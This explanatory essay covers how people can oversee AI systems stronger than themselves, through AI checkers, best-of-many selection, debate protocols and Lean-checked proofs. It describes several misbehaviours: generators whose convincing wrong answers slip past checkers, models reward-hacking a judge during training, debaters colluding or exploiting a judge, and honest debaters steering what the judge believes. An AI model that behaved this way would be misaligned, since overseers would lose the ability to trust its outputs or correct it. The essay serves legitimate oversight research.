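Wei thinks some tasks take as long to check as to do, or longer. Checking the sum of two 900-digit numbers means adding them again. Someone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a few seconds, but finding out whether it is healthy would take years.

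### How checking fares as the generator improves

Factoring suggests that a check can work equally well however capable the generator is, but *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) found a very different pattern when language models checked one another's reasoning. The study tested GPT-4o and 14 open models with 2 to 72 billion weights. Each model answered questions and checked answers. The questions were 2,347 mathematics problems, 1,196 knowledge questions, and 901 questions on reasoning in ordinary language. A checking model saw a question and a worked solution but no answer key, and it wrote out its reasoning before declaring the solution correct or incorrect.

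Wrong answers from stronger models were much harder to catch. On mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B rejected 68% of the wrong answers from the small model Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those from the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weaker models often contradicted themselves, while stronger ones tended to make a mistake early, such as overlooking a case, and then reason consistently from it, so the solution looked sound.

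Stronger models also make fewer mistakes, so their accepted answers can be more accurate overall even though the check catches a smaller share of those mistakes. Suppose a weak model is right half the time, a strong one is right 90% of the time, and the checker accepts 90% of correct answers from both. With the two rejection rates above, the check reduces the share of wrong answers from 50% to 26% for the weak model and from 10% to 9% for the strong one. The strong model's overseer gets better answers, but almost none of the improvement comes from her check, and the errors that remain are the most convincing.

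A stronger checker did not always help. Models that were better at solving problems were generally better at checking answers too, but checking accuracy levelled off at around 65% on hard mathematics problems, where guessing would give 50%, and hardly improved on hard questions in the other two areas. In mathematics, GPT-4o and the much smaller Qwen2.5-7B both improved the accuracy of the accepted answers only a little, and by similar amounts, when the problems were very easy or very hard, or when a strong model had written the answers.

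Checkers also rejected correct solutions, especially on hard problems. They often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so they would reject a correct solution if their own was wrong. On the hard problems, 39% of the mistaken rejections involved this kind of error.

Checking helped more when a weaker model had produced the answers. On one set of moderately easy mathematics problems, Gemma2-27B's accuracy was 10.3 percentage points higher than Gemma2-9B's. After GPT-4o filtered both models' answers, the difference fell to 2.5 points.

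Today's models are far more capable than the ones Zhou and colleagues tested, so the exact rates are out of date. All the questions had known answers, the checkers were AI models, and nobody told the generators to deceive the checkers. Trained people might do better than the AI checkers, and a deceptive system might be harder to catch.

Multiplying the proposed factors of a number tests directly whether they are correct, whereas a model reading a worked solution judges whether the reasoning looks right. Better generators produce wrong answers that look more like right ones, so the model's judgment becomes less reliable, while multiplication works as well as before.

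### Choosing the best of many answers

Overseers often have a system write many answers, score each one with a check, and keep the one that scores highest. The score need not match the answer's true quality exactly. Both can be scaled to have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. If they are jointly normal with correlation ρ, meaning that together they follow a two-dimensional bell curve, an answer with score *s* has an expected quality of ρ*s*.

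Let *m*_N be the average highest score among *N* answers. On average, a perfect check chooses an answer of quality *m*_N, and an imperfect check whose scores have correlation ρ with quality chooses one of quality ρ*m*_N. A check with a correlation of 0.5 therefore gives half the benefit of a perfect check, whether it chooses from ten answers or ten thousand.

In this model, an imperfect check always helps, and it helps more when there are more answers to choose from. But the score also overstates quality by more as the number of answers grows. With a correlation of ρ = 0.5, the best-scoring of 1,000 answers has an average score of about 3.2 but an average quality of only 1.6. A better check can also save a great deal of computing. A check with ρ = 0.8 does as well with ten answers as a check with ρ = 0.5 does with about 90.

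The result depends on the bell curve, which makes extreme errors in the score as rare as extreme quality. If very large errors are more common than very high quality, the top-scoring answer out of a huge number will usually rank first because of an error. Choosing from more answers then stops helping, and the quality of the chosen answer can fall back towards the average.

Quality can fall below average if the features that earn the highest scores are harmful. Suppose one answer in 1,000 has a well-disguised fault, so that it scores higher on the check than every ordinary answer but has a true quality of −5. The last column below adds such answers to the case where the check has ρ = 0.5.

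| Number of answers | Perfect check | Check with ρ = 0.5 | Same check, with disguised faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 1.25 | 0.66 |
| 1,000 | 3.24 | 1.62 | −2.57 |

With ten answers, the disguised faults make almost no difference, because the chance that any answer has one is only 1%. With 1,000 answers, the chance is 63%, and the check picks the faulty answer every time there is one. An overseer who had tested the check on small batches would have had little warning of this.

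Training a model against a check can exploit the check's errors more thoroughly than using it to choose between answers. If disguised faults score well, training will make them more common than one in 1,000. Developers measured the correlation on answers the model wrote before that training, so it may no longer hold.

### When there is too much to review

A reliable check is of little use if nobody has time to do it. Wei quotes Brandolini's law, that refuting nonsense takes ten times as much energy as producing it. AI systems make this imbalance worse because producing work with them takes so little effort.

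A reviewer who works six hours a day and spends ten minutes on each item checks 36 items a day. If a system produces 3,600 items a day, she sees 1% of them. When 100 of those items share a fault that she would recognise, a random sample of 36 has about a 64% chance of including at least one. When only one item has the fault, the chance is 1%. Sampling is therefore a good way to find frequent faults and decide whether to retrain a system, but a very poor way to stop a single disastrous output.

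She could spend two minutes on each item and check five times as many. She would catch more of the obvious faults but miss every fault that takes longer than two minutes to notice.

An automated filter can choose which items she sees. If it flags the right 36, she can spend her ten minutes on each of them. But if the filter is a language model that judges whether the work looks sound, Zhou and colleagues' results suggest that it will miss more of the faults as the system improves, so the reviewer would mostly see the obvious errors.

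The volume of a system's actions matters less if people can undo them. People can correct a web page after a complaint, but they can't undo a drug injection or a bank transfer to a thief. A reviewer has to check actions like these beforehand, so either the system waits for the reviewer or the reviewer approves them without properly checking.

### Checks that survive a large gap

Whether checking remains easier across a large capability gap depends on the claim being checked, and a single piece of work can involve several claims. If a hospital asks a far more capable AI system to plan next month's shifts for 200 nurses, a simple program can confirm that every ward has enough staff and that every nurse gets the legally required rest. It can also compare the total wages with last month's. These checks don't become harder when a more capable system writes the plan, because the plan contains all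 the evidence.

The system might also claim that no cheaper plan is possible. In general, nobody knows of a short certificate for claims like this. A judge can still reach a reliable verdict on some claims that lack a certificate by questioning whoever makes them. The hospital may not need to settle this claim, since it can adopt a plan that is lawful and cheaper than the last without knowing whether it is the best.

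If the system predicts that the new shifts won't drive experienced nurses to resign, the managers can read its argument or wait and see. In Zhou and colleagues' experiments, checks like reading the argument became less reliable as the generators improved. Waiting gives better evidence, but the evidence may come after the nurses have left. Trying the plan on two wards first would limit the damage if the prediction is wrong.

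The managers would have the most trouble with harms they hadn't thought of. For example, the plan might always put the same inexperienced nurses together on Sunday nights. A manager could confirm this in a minute once someone pointed it out, but no check on wages or rest hours would have revealed it. A more capable system could look for such problems, but the managers would still have to decide how far to trust it when it reported none.

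## Judging a debate between systems stronger than the judge

The hospital's managers can't directly check the first AI system's claim that no cheaper staffing plan exists, but they could reward a second system for finding one. If it succeeds, a simple program can confirm in seconds that the new plan is lawful and costs less, which refutes the claim. If it finds nothing, the claim has at least passed a test.

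Complexity theorists have studied similar contests in which the capability gap is unbounded. A judge with limited computing time faces provers, systems with unlimited computing power that try to convince her, and she can't trust any of them.

### Questioning a single prover

The simplest way for a prover to convince the judge is to send a certificate, such as a completed Sudoku grid, but for many claims nobody knows of one. In an interactive proof, the judge also asks questions, which she picks at random so that a liar can't prepare for them. Suppose a taster claims that two wines are different, though they taste the same to the judge. Nothing he could write down would prove it. But she can toss a coin out of his sight to decide which bottle to pour from, then ask him which it was. If the wines are identical, even a gifted taster can only guess, and his chance of getting 20 answers in a row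 right is less than one in a million. The judge's protection comes from the hidden coin, so it doesn't weaken as the taster's ability grows.

Interactive proofs can settle far more problems than certificates can. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve, given unlimited time, with memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Finding the cheapest staffing plan needs little memory, because a program can check plans one at a time and keep only the cheapest so far, but it might take trillions of years. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* notes that a judge with limited time can verify any PSPACE computation by questioning a prover with unlimited computing power.

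The standard proof of that result turns the computation into algebra, which the judge tests at random values. This works when someone can describe the computation exactly, but nobody knows how to do it when the computation depends on human judgments, such as whether a plan treats the nurses fairly.

### Setting two provers against each other

In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed having a second AI system find faults in the first one's case. In this zero-sum game, the two systems take turns making short statements about a question or a proposed action, and a person decides which gave the most true and useful information. In the mathematical version, a limited judge can get the right answer to any question in PSPACE if both sides play perfectly, but only to questions in NP if the judge sees just one side's answer and evidence.

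The proof works by narrowing the dispute. Suppose one debater, Alice, claims that a computation of 2^100 steps, which the judge could never run, ends in "yes". Alice states exactly what the computer's memory contains at the halfway point. If her final answer is false, at least one half must contain a mistake, and the other debater, Bob, picks the half he disputes. Alice then states the memory's contents at the middle of that half, and so on. After 100 rounds only a single step is in dispute, and the judge checks it. That step is correct if Alice told the truth throughout, whichever halves Bob chose, but if she lied, Bob can always choose halves that contain a mistake, so the judge will find that the last step is wrong.

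The proof requires Alice to know the memory's contents after 2^99 steps and Bob to know whether she is right, and it assumes that both can.

Irving and colleagues also ran a small experiment in which the judge was a program that recognised handwritten digits from only a few pixels. When two debating programs chose the pixels, the judge's accuracy rose from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels, and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four.

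### Cross-examination

A judge doesn't need 100 rounds if Alice writes everything down at the start. This idea, called cross-examination, appears in work that a team at OpenAI did in 2019 on getting correct answers from experts when the evaluator isn't one (Barnes, Christiano and colleagues, in *Writeup*). It has three steps:

1. Alice writes out the result of every step in the computation.
2. Bob either accepts her work or points to one step whose result doesn't follow from its inputs.
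3. The judge checks that step and ignores the rest.

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *Debate is efficient with your time*, worked out how little the judge has to read. They describe the computation as a circuit, a network of gates that each combine two bits (zeros or ones) into one. If the circuit has *s* gates, Bob needs log₂(*s*) bits to say which gate he disputes. The judge reads those, plus Alice's value for the gate and for its two inputs, so she reads at most

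log₂(*s*) + 3 bits.

For a computation of 2^40 steps, about a trillion, the judge needs 40 + 3 = 43 bits. A computation twice as long would add one bit. Checking the gate is trivial. If Alice wrote that an AND gate with inputs 1 and 0 gives 1, the judge can spot the mistake just by knowing that AND gives 1 only when both inputs are 1. Without Bob, the judge would have to choose a step at random, and her chance of finding a single mistake would be about one in a trillion.

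The judge can't read much less than that. If the answer depends on all of a million input bits, she has to read at least 20 bits in any debate. Brown-Cohen and colleagues also prove that for any problem debate can settle efficiently, the judge needs to read only a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the input's length.

The bound covers only what the judge reads. Alice still has to write out a trillion results, and Bob has to find the incorrect one. Bits are also a poor measure of human effort, because a person may need an hour to understand a single disputed step in a tax calculation. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open whether a judge could read similarly little in debates between real language models.

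### What the theorems assume

These results hold whatever the size of the capability gap, but they rely on three assumptions:

- The judge answers each small question correctly.
- The large question splits into small questions of that kind.
- The debater who defends the truth can find the arguments that win.

If the provers have unlimited power, the opponent will by definition find a cheaper staffing plan if one exists, so its failure to find one proves that there isn't one. A real AI system may fail because it searched badly, so the managers must also trust its skill at searching.

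### Obfuscated arguments

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of a debate that works. One system writes a large change to a program and another reviews it. The reviewer claims that a certain function returns a wrong value. The first system traces through the function, assuming that a library (a collection of ready-made code) behaves as documented. The reviewer replies that the organization running the program uses a different version of the library. The judge can look up the version number without understanding the rest of the code.

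Debate can fail if the dispute never reaches a question the judge can answer. Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 1,000 steps, one of which is flawed, and neither system has enough computing power to tell which. Bob may know from other evidence that the claim is false, but if he challenges a step at random, he will miss the flawed one 999 times out of 1,000. The judge can't take his word that a mistake exists, because he could make the same complaint about a true argument with difficult steps. Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Beth Barnes described it in 2020, after it had appeared without being planned in earlier experiments.

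Doubly-efficient debate, proposed by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, avoids the problem by making the debaters write out a complete argument that a person could judge at every point. An honest debater with realistic computing power can then always win. But the programmer in the example would have to document how and why every piece of the code works, and the method applies to fewer problems.

Prover–estimator debate tries to let the judge assess a claim without checking every part of the argument for it. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller ones. Bob, the estimator, gives each a probability of being true, without having to identify which one is false. Alice then chooses one and argues that his probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that point. If she has hidden a mistake so well that neither of them can locate it, Bob can assign low probabilities to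 all the smaller claims, and she can't show that any particular probability is unreasonable. Bob needs computing power comparable to Alice's.

But Bob can also defeat some true arguments this way. To be sure of winning, an honest Alice needs a stable argument, one whose conclusion doesn't change much when the probabilities of the smaller claims change slightly. The protocol rejects all unstable arguments because it has no way to separate the true ones from the false ones. Rejecting a true argument is safer than accepting a false one, but the overseer again loses good work that she can't check.

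An earlier preprint of the same work defined stability in a way that made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers found and fixed the error, and joined the July 2026 version as co-authors. The corrected guarantee still holds only on average over many questions, so some verdicts may be wrong.

### Arguments that survive a few mistakes

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a guarantee for each individual question in the same class of problems. Its example is a claim that counts as true if most of the relevant published papers are correct and support it. Suppose there are 99 papers, and Alice claims that 66 of them are correct and support the claim. If most of the 99 don't meet that standard, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of her 66 don't. If Bob picks one of the 66 at random, he has about a one-in-four chance of exposing her, and ten picks give him about a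 95% chance.

If Alice claims that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support her, a single bad paper overturns the majority, and Bob might have to check all 50. Under Li and colleagues' rules, he can instead win by showing that her claim is too sensitive to small errors. Honesty is then the best strategy for each debater, whatever the other one does.

Each paper may need its own argument, which splits into further claims. If Bob has a one-in-four chance of following a lie down each level, his chance of following it through five levels is 1 in 4^5, or 1 in 1,024. About 3,000 attempts would give him a 95% chance of finding it. That is far fewer than the 99^5 (about 9.5 billion) claims he would have to examine to check the whole bottom level, but with ten levels he would need about three million attempts. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgment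 as a black box that only answers questions.

These protocols work well for conclusions supported by many separate pieces of evidence but poorly for long deductions. An argument with 50 necessary steps fails if any one of them is wrong, which makes it as fragile as the claim about exactly 50 papers.

### When the judge is wrong

Cross-examination leaves the judge one small question to answer, so one wrong answer can decide the debate. A judge who averages 95% accuracy on small questions may do worse in debates, because the debaters choose which question she gets and may choose one of the hardest.

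Lechner, Pathak and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate*, studied how wrong verdicts affect systems that learn from them. In their model, the debaters face a series of questions. For each one, they propose an answer, argue about it and hear the judge's verdict, but they never see the true answer. If the verdicts are always right, the best strategy makes at most *d* mistakes, where *d* depends on the problem. With *k* wrong verdicts, some problems force every strategy to make on the order of *d* × *k* mistakes. If *d* is 10 and the judge errs 100 times, that is 1,000 mistakes multiplied by a constant that the theorem does not specify.

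Wrong labels do much less harm in ordinary learning from labelled examples. There, 100 wrong labels lead to roughly 100 mistakes plus an amount that grows more slowly, so over a long run the learner is wrong about as often as its labels are. In debate, the learner may stay wrong far more often than the judge. Lechner and colleagues show, however, that the damage is limited, since a suitable strategy makes at most 16*dk* mistakes on average. Their lower bound comes from problems they built to be difficult, and typical problems could be easier.

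They also construct a problem on which competing debaters can get half of all answers wrong while cooperating ones make at most one mistake, and they suggest that developers explore cooperation. But developers want debate mainly for systems whose honesty they can't assume, and two such systems could also cooperate to mislead the judge.

Human judges make systematic as well as random errors. In a study of 369 people, *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) found that a side's style of argument could shift verdicts in its favour by 8.6 percentage points on average, whether or not that side was right.

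A debate can do harm even when the judge reaches the correct verdict. In *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate*, Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) show mathematically that an honest, winning debater still has some freedom to choose what it presents, and can use it to influence what the judge learns about other matters. They propose that the opposing debater also look for small deviations that persist over many rounds, which limits this influence but gives the judge more work. For example, a manager who uses a debate to decide whether a staffing plan is lawful should be wary of anything else it has persuaded her of.

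### Whether the gap is one of computing power

Lechner and colleagues doubt that unlimited provers are a good model of a superhuman AI system. According to a widely held hypothesis, the extended Church–Turing thesis, a quantum computer could efficiently simulate any computer that physics allows. Most theorists don't expect quantum computers to solve every case of the hardest problems in NP efficiently. If the thesis and this expectation are both right, no physical AI system will solve them efficiently either, and the hardest problems in PSPACE are even further out of reach.

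AI systems succeed at some tasks that are extremely hard in theory. Lechner and colleagues give the example of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. They think it succeeds because it has learned something about the proteins that occur in nature, which are a tiny and unusual part of all the cases a theorist must consider. An AI system's advantage over people may therefore come less from raw computation than from facts and patterns that it has learned and people haven't.

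How a system reached its conclusion affects what a judge has to check. If the system has worked through a long calculation, its opponent can point to a bad step. If it has found in ten million patient records that a drug harms people with a rare gene, there may be no single step to dispute. The opponent could still challenge a sample of the records, or the judge could ask for a clinical trial. But she might have to take a great deal on trust if the pattern is too complicated to state, as the patterns in AlphaFold's weights probably are.

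### Experiments with human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews early experiments, which gave mixed results. In 2022, short debates did not make judges more accurate at answering questions about a text. In 2023 and 2024, debate did help when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't. When the judge could see everything the debaters saw, debate did not reliably beat having the judge answer alone, so part of its benefit probably came from the debaters quoting evidence the judge lacked.

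Researchers often compare debate with consultancy, in which a single system argues for an answer and the judge questions it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) reports that judges in the 2023 and 2024 experiments were less accurate under consultancy than under debate when the consultant had to defend a wrong answer half the time. In consultancies with human judges, the judges made many mistakes because the consultant obscured the relevant evidence.

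Carro and colleagues ran experiments with 507 people on ten scientific and technical developments that few people know well, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. One copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 defended a true statement and another defended a false one, in three turns of at most 100 words each. The researchers arranged for about half of the participants to start with a mistaken belief about the topic. They also had weaker AI models judge the same debates.

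| Judge | Correct before the debate | Correct after it |
|---|---|---|
| People | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.8% | 90.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 78.9% |
| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The changes for people, GPT-5.2 and Gemma-3-4B were statistically significant. Consultancy did nothing for human judges, whose accuracy went from 51% to 49%.

The human result is encouraging but modest. People began at 41% accuracy, so random guessing, which would give 50%, would have raised their score by nine points. After the debate they were still wrong more than 40% of the time, and Lechner and colleagues' result is most worrying when systems are trained on verdicts like these. The models already answered most questions correctly before the debate, which left less room for improvement.

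Some simple measures made the human verdicts more useful. When Carro and colleagues combined several people's votes and gave more weight to confident voters, accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it. Discussing the debate in a group did not improve accuracy further. In two of the experiments, 61% of individual judges were right, compared with 75% of those who rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100. Only about a quarter of the judges were that confident, so an overseer who relied on them alone would have to leave most questions undecided.

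These debates differ from the ones in the theorems. The participants read a few hundred words and chose the more convincing side, without anyone narrowing the dispute to a single fact they could check.

### Experiments with weaker AI judges

Researchers can study when debate helps a weaker judge by using tasks that a computer can score. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used programming problems and visual logic puzzles. A strong model proposed a solution, a second copy of it agreed or disagreed, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was correct. The researchers scored the judge separately on correct and incorrect solutions and averaged the two scores, so that it couldn't do well by approving everything.

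Adding the critic improved the judge's score by 7 to 16 points over consultancy for three of five pairs of models and made no difference for the other two. Most of the gain came from rejecting wrong solutions.

Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones and the judge then checked the critic's objections. In the pairs that didn't benefit, judges tended to summarise the objections instead. The size of the gap in problem-solving ability didn't explain which pairs benefited. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, only 12.5%, yet debate raised the judge's score by 14 points. Qwen3.5-35B solved 65% of the programming problems and its judge 52%, but debate didn't help. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern suggests that a wider gap can help the judge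 if the critic's ability to spot errors grows with it.

The extra rounds of argument were unnecessary in this experiment. A single critique gave nearly all the benefit.

Training is a harder test, because the debaters can adapt to the judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash model on competition mathematics, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. The judge read only the model's solution in one version, and also read a critique written by the same model in the other. The judge had no answer key, and its weights stayed fixed.

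Without the critique, the model's rewards kept rising while its accuracy fell, because it was learning to satisfy the judge instead of solving the problems. With the critique, the judge stayed reliable for much longer. The model's accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without the critique, and held up as training continued. Training against the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between training without the critique and training against the true answers. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key wouldn't know when accuracy had peaked and training should stop.

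The capability gap here was small, since the judge could solve about 67% of the problems itself. The model learned to exploit a weaker judge faster, though adding a round in which the model answered the critique made up for this.

Debate also had to be balanced carefully, because in early runs the critic learned to exploit the judge and won almost every time. Limiting critiques to 150 words stopped this, but a critic can no longer explain a subtle mistake if doing so takes 300 words.

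## Machine-checked proofs

A debate ends with a person's verdict, and a person can be wrong about even a small question. With a machine-checked proof, nobody has to judge the argument. A person or an AI system writes the proof in a formal language, and a small program checks every step. Mathematicians had reasons to want such a check long before AI. In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and nobody pointed out the mistake in print until 1890.

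### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. One of the most widely used is Lean. The user writes a statement in Lean's language, in which every symbol has a fixed meaning, and then writes a proof of it. OpenAI's *Solving (some) formal math olympiad problems* includes an example from a school competition, which is to prove that for every whole number *n* from 9 upwards,

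((*n* + 2)! − (*n* + 1)!) / *n*!

is a perfect square. Here *n*! means the product of all the whole numbers from 1 to *n*. The formal statement is that there is a whole number *x* whose square equals this expression. OpenAI's language model proposed *x* = *n* + 1, which left only some algebra. The expression simplifies to (*n* + 2)(*n* + 1) − (*n* + 1), which is (*n* + 1)². With *n* = 9, that is 110 − 10 = 100, the square of 10.

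The user can give Lean short commands, such as one to simplify an equation, and each may stand for many smaller steps. Lean expands them into a complete proof and passes it to the kernel, a small program that checks that each step follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic on a fixed list. For example, one rule allows B to be concluded from "A" and "if A, then B". If any step fits no rule, the kernel rejects the whole proof.

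The kernel gives the same result whether a student or a superintelligence wrote the proof. If the axioms (the statements a proof may assume) are true, and each rule leads only from truths to other truths, every step is true, including the last. Even a prover with unlimited computing power can't write a valid proof that 2 + 2 = 5, because there isn't one. In principle, a machine-checked proof can therefore remain reliable however large the capability gap is.

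The kernel rejects plausible mistakes like those that misled the AI checkers Zhou and colleagues tested. The person who runs it doesn't have to understand the proof, but she needs enough computing time, since longer proofs take longer to check.

### What the kernel leaves to people

The kernel establishes only that a statement follows from the axioms. People still have to decide:

- whether the statement, and the definitions it uses, mean what they intended;
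- whether to accept the axioms;
- whether the kernel and the computer that runs it work properly;
- whether the formal model matches the world, if the proof is about anything outside mathematics.

The axioms are the easiest to deal with, because Lean can list every axiom a proof uses. *OpenFrontiers* (2026), a collection of open research problems, accepts Lean proofs only if they use no axioms beyond Lean's three standard ones. It also builds each theorem from its own stored copy of the problem, so a submitter can't alter the statement to be proved.

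A programming error in the kernel could let a false proof through, and a very capable prover might find such an error before people did. But the kernel is small enough for experts to read line by line. Programmers have also written several independent checkers for Lean proofs, and a false proof would have to pass all of them.

Definitions are harder, because a small mistake can make a theorem trivial. *LeanReviewBench* (Qiu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) describes such a mistake from a project on statistical learning. The theorem was about a series of random amounts, like winnings from fair bets. A bet is fair if its expected payout is zero, given everything the players know beforehand. Because an index was off by one, the formal definitions required the players to know each result before the bet. A fair bet with a known result can only pay zero, so the theorem covered only bets where nobody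 won or lost anything. Lean will still accept a valid proof of such a theorem.

### A sorting program

A specification is a precise statement of what a program, proof or plan has to achieve. Suppose a company asks an AI system for a program that sorts numbers and a proof that its output is always in ascending order. The system could supply a program that always returns an empty list. The proof would be valid and very short, because an empty list contains no numbers in the wrong order.

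The company can add requirements until no useless output is left. For the input 3, 1, 1:

| What the specification requires of the output | An output it allows |
|---|---|
| Ascending order | An empty list |
| Ascending order and the same length as the input | 0, 0, 0 |
| Ascending order and the same numbers as the input | 1, 3 |
| Ascending order and each number as often as in the input | Only 1, 1, 3 |

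The last version determines what the output must be, but it doesn't limit how long the program may take or rule out sending a copy of the list to someone else.

A programmer can find these omissions in a few minutes by thinking of silly outputs. It's much less clear who would find one in a million-line specification. At 200 lines an hour, reading it once would take 5,000 hours, or about two and a half years of full-time work. To notice an omission, the reader would also have to know already what the specification should contain.

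Some tools reduce how much a person has to read. Qiu and colleagues cite one that, for the main theorem of a Lean project on Brownian motion (a kind of random movement), narrows 227 linked definitions and results to 14 for a person to check. Most of the others matter for the proof but don't affect what the theorem means.

Another approach is to look for flaws in the specification before using it. *OpenFrontiers* used two AI reviewers to examine each of 200 formal statements. The first compared the statement clause by clause with the original source, and the second looked for loopholes that would make it trivial to prove or refute. This suits a weak overseer quite well, because an omission like the one that allows the empty list is easy to confirm once a reviewer points it out.

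In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) argues that once AI agents write more code than people can read, people should check the decisions and contracts that the code must respect, because these are shorter and change less often. Automatic checks would then compare every change with them. But written requirements also go out of date, so a program can meet its specification even when the specification no longer describes what anyone needs. Gholinejad looked at 452 popular software projects, nearly half of which had a file of instructions for coding agents. In the median file that named locations within the project, between 9.5% and 22% of those locations no longer existed. A broken reference isn't necessarily a harmful instruction, however, and the paper promotes Gholinejad's own tool without measuring its effect.

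### OpenAI's mathematics of 2026

The largest recent test of how people cope with AI-written proofs began on 6 October 2026. That day OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model on 372 mathematical problems, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the company had given the model roughly 4,000 problems.

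About 42% of the main results had Lean proofs, according to Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026). An early survey, *What the Machine Invented* (2026), labelled the main result as formalized in 19 of the 38 groups of manuscripts it sampled. Those labels mostly record which files were present, and don't mean that anyone ran the proofs or compared them fully with the manuscripts.

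Within a day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error. The error invalidated an argument in one and a construction that the other two relied on. Mint's *Why are mathematicians concerned about OpenAI’s AI solving problems* reports that OpenAI also revised 14 others. Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told Scientific American that he expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. According to Infobae, he was mainly concerned about the proofs without Lean verification, which make up more than half of the total.

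Other AI systems have caught some errors in written proofs and missed others. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that an AI reviewing tool, OSVerify, found a significant mistake in each of eleven OpenAI preprints. Experts confirmed the mistakes, which OpenAI's own review had missed, but the main conclusions survived revision. The tool also found an error in a draft proof of another long-standing conjecture, after twelve rounds of checking by other AI systems had found none. An AI review that finds no errors therefore gives only limited reassurance, whereas a proof assistant's kernel checks every step.

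Even a Lean proof doesn't guarantee the result in the manuscript. One manuscript in OpenAI's collection is about two-dimensional simplicial complexes, which are shapes built from points, edges and triangles. Qiu and colleagues point out that the formal version leaves out the two-dimensional requirement. OpenAI's documentation acknowledges the omission, but a reader who saw only that Lean had accepted the proof would miss it.

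A written proof can also differ from the formal one. In September, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion always have well-behaved solutions. Mint reports that the model took about 88 hours to develop the solution and that formalizing and checking it took another 17. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, found that the Lean proof was not a translation of the written one. At one point, the written proof claims a bound that requires four more derivatives of the input than of the output. The corresponding Lean result is weaker because it requires five, and it is proved differently.

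They show how this can happen with a much simpler claim, that *x*³ − *x*² − *x* + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1. They gave a chatbot a written proof that factored the expression as (*x* − 1)(*x* + 1)². That is wrong, because at *x* = 0 the expression equals 1 and the product equals −1. When asked to write the argument in Lean, the chatbot used the correct factors, (*x* − 1)²(*x* + 1). Lean accepted this version, although the written proof was still wrong.

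Bastounis and colleagues claim that the Lean code is no evidence that OpenAI's written proof is right, but they don't claim the proof is wrong. OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and Hansen himself thinks the Lean code does solve the problem. If he is right, someone who needs only the answer can rely on the code, but it gives no assurance to a mathematician who builds on a lemma from the written paper.

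People can also disagree about whether a proved theorem is the one that mattered. In October OpenAI announced a proof of the existence of Yang–Mills theory, a mathematical framework behind particle physics, and described this as part of another famous prize problem. After a committee of physicists released the Lean code, Peter Woit of Columbia University argued in *The Yang-Mills Publicity Stunt* that the proof establishes only a weak form of existence. The official description of the problem explicitly excludes that form unless further results accompany it. Running the kernel again couldn't settle this dispute, because it is about what the theorem means and what OpenAI claimed for it.

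Machine-written proofs may also be harder to learn from. Aryal (2026), in *Studying proof data with proof theory*, compared formal proofs from 96 OpenAI projects with Lean's main library, mathlib. Intermediate claims should normally shorten a proof, because the proof can reuse them. But 40% of OpenAI's proofs were longer with their intermediate claims than without them, compared with 13% of mathlib's. The added length doesn't affect whether a proof is valid, but it makes the main idea harder to find.

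### How often formal statements are wrong

Experts make mistakes in formal statements quite often. For *A dataset of formalised theorem statements from the Annals of Mathematics* (2026), mathematicians wrote and reviewed formal versions of 50 theorems by hand. AI audits then found mistakes in 11 of the formal versions. In seven other cases, the Annals paper had omitted an assumption, usually a trivial one, without which the theorem was false. The team corrected these problems before release, and nobody had found another mistake by the time the dataset paper appeared.

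The same paper reports that FormalConjectures, a public collection of 3,604 formal statements, had accepted 511 corrections by 2 October 2026, or about 14 for every 100 statements. Some statements may have needed more than one correction.

These errors would add up in a long specification. If each of 100 definitions independently had a 1% chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance of at least one error would be 63%.

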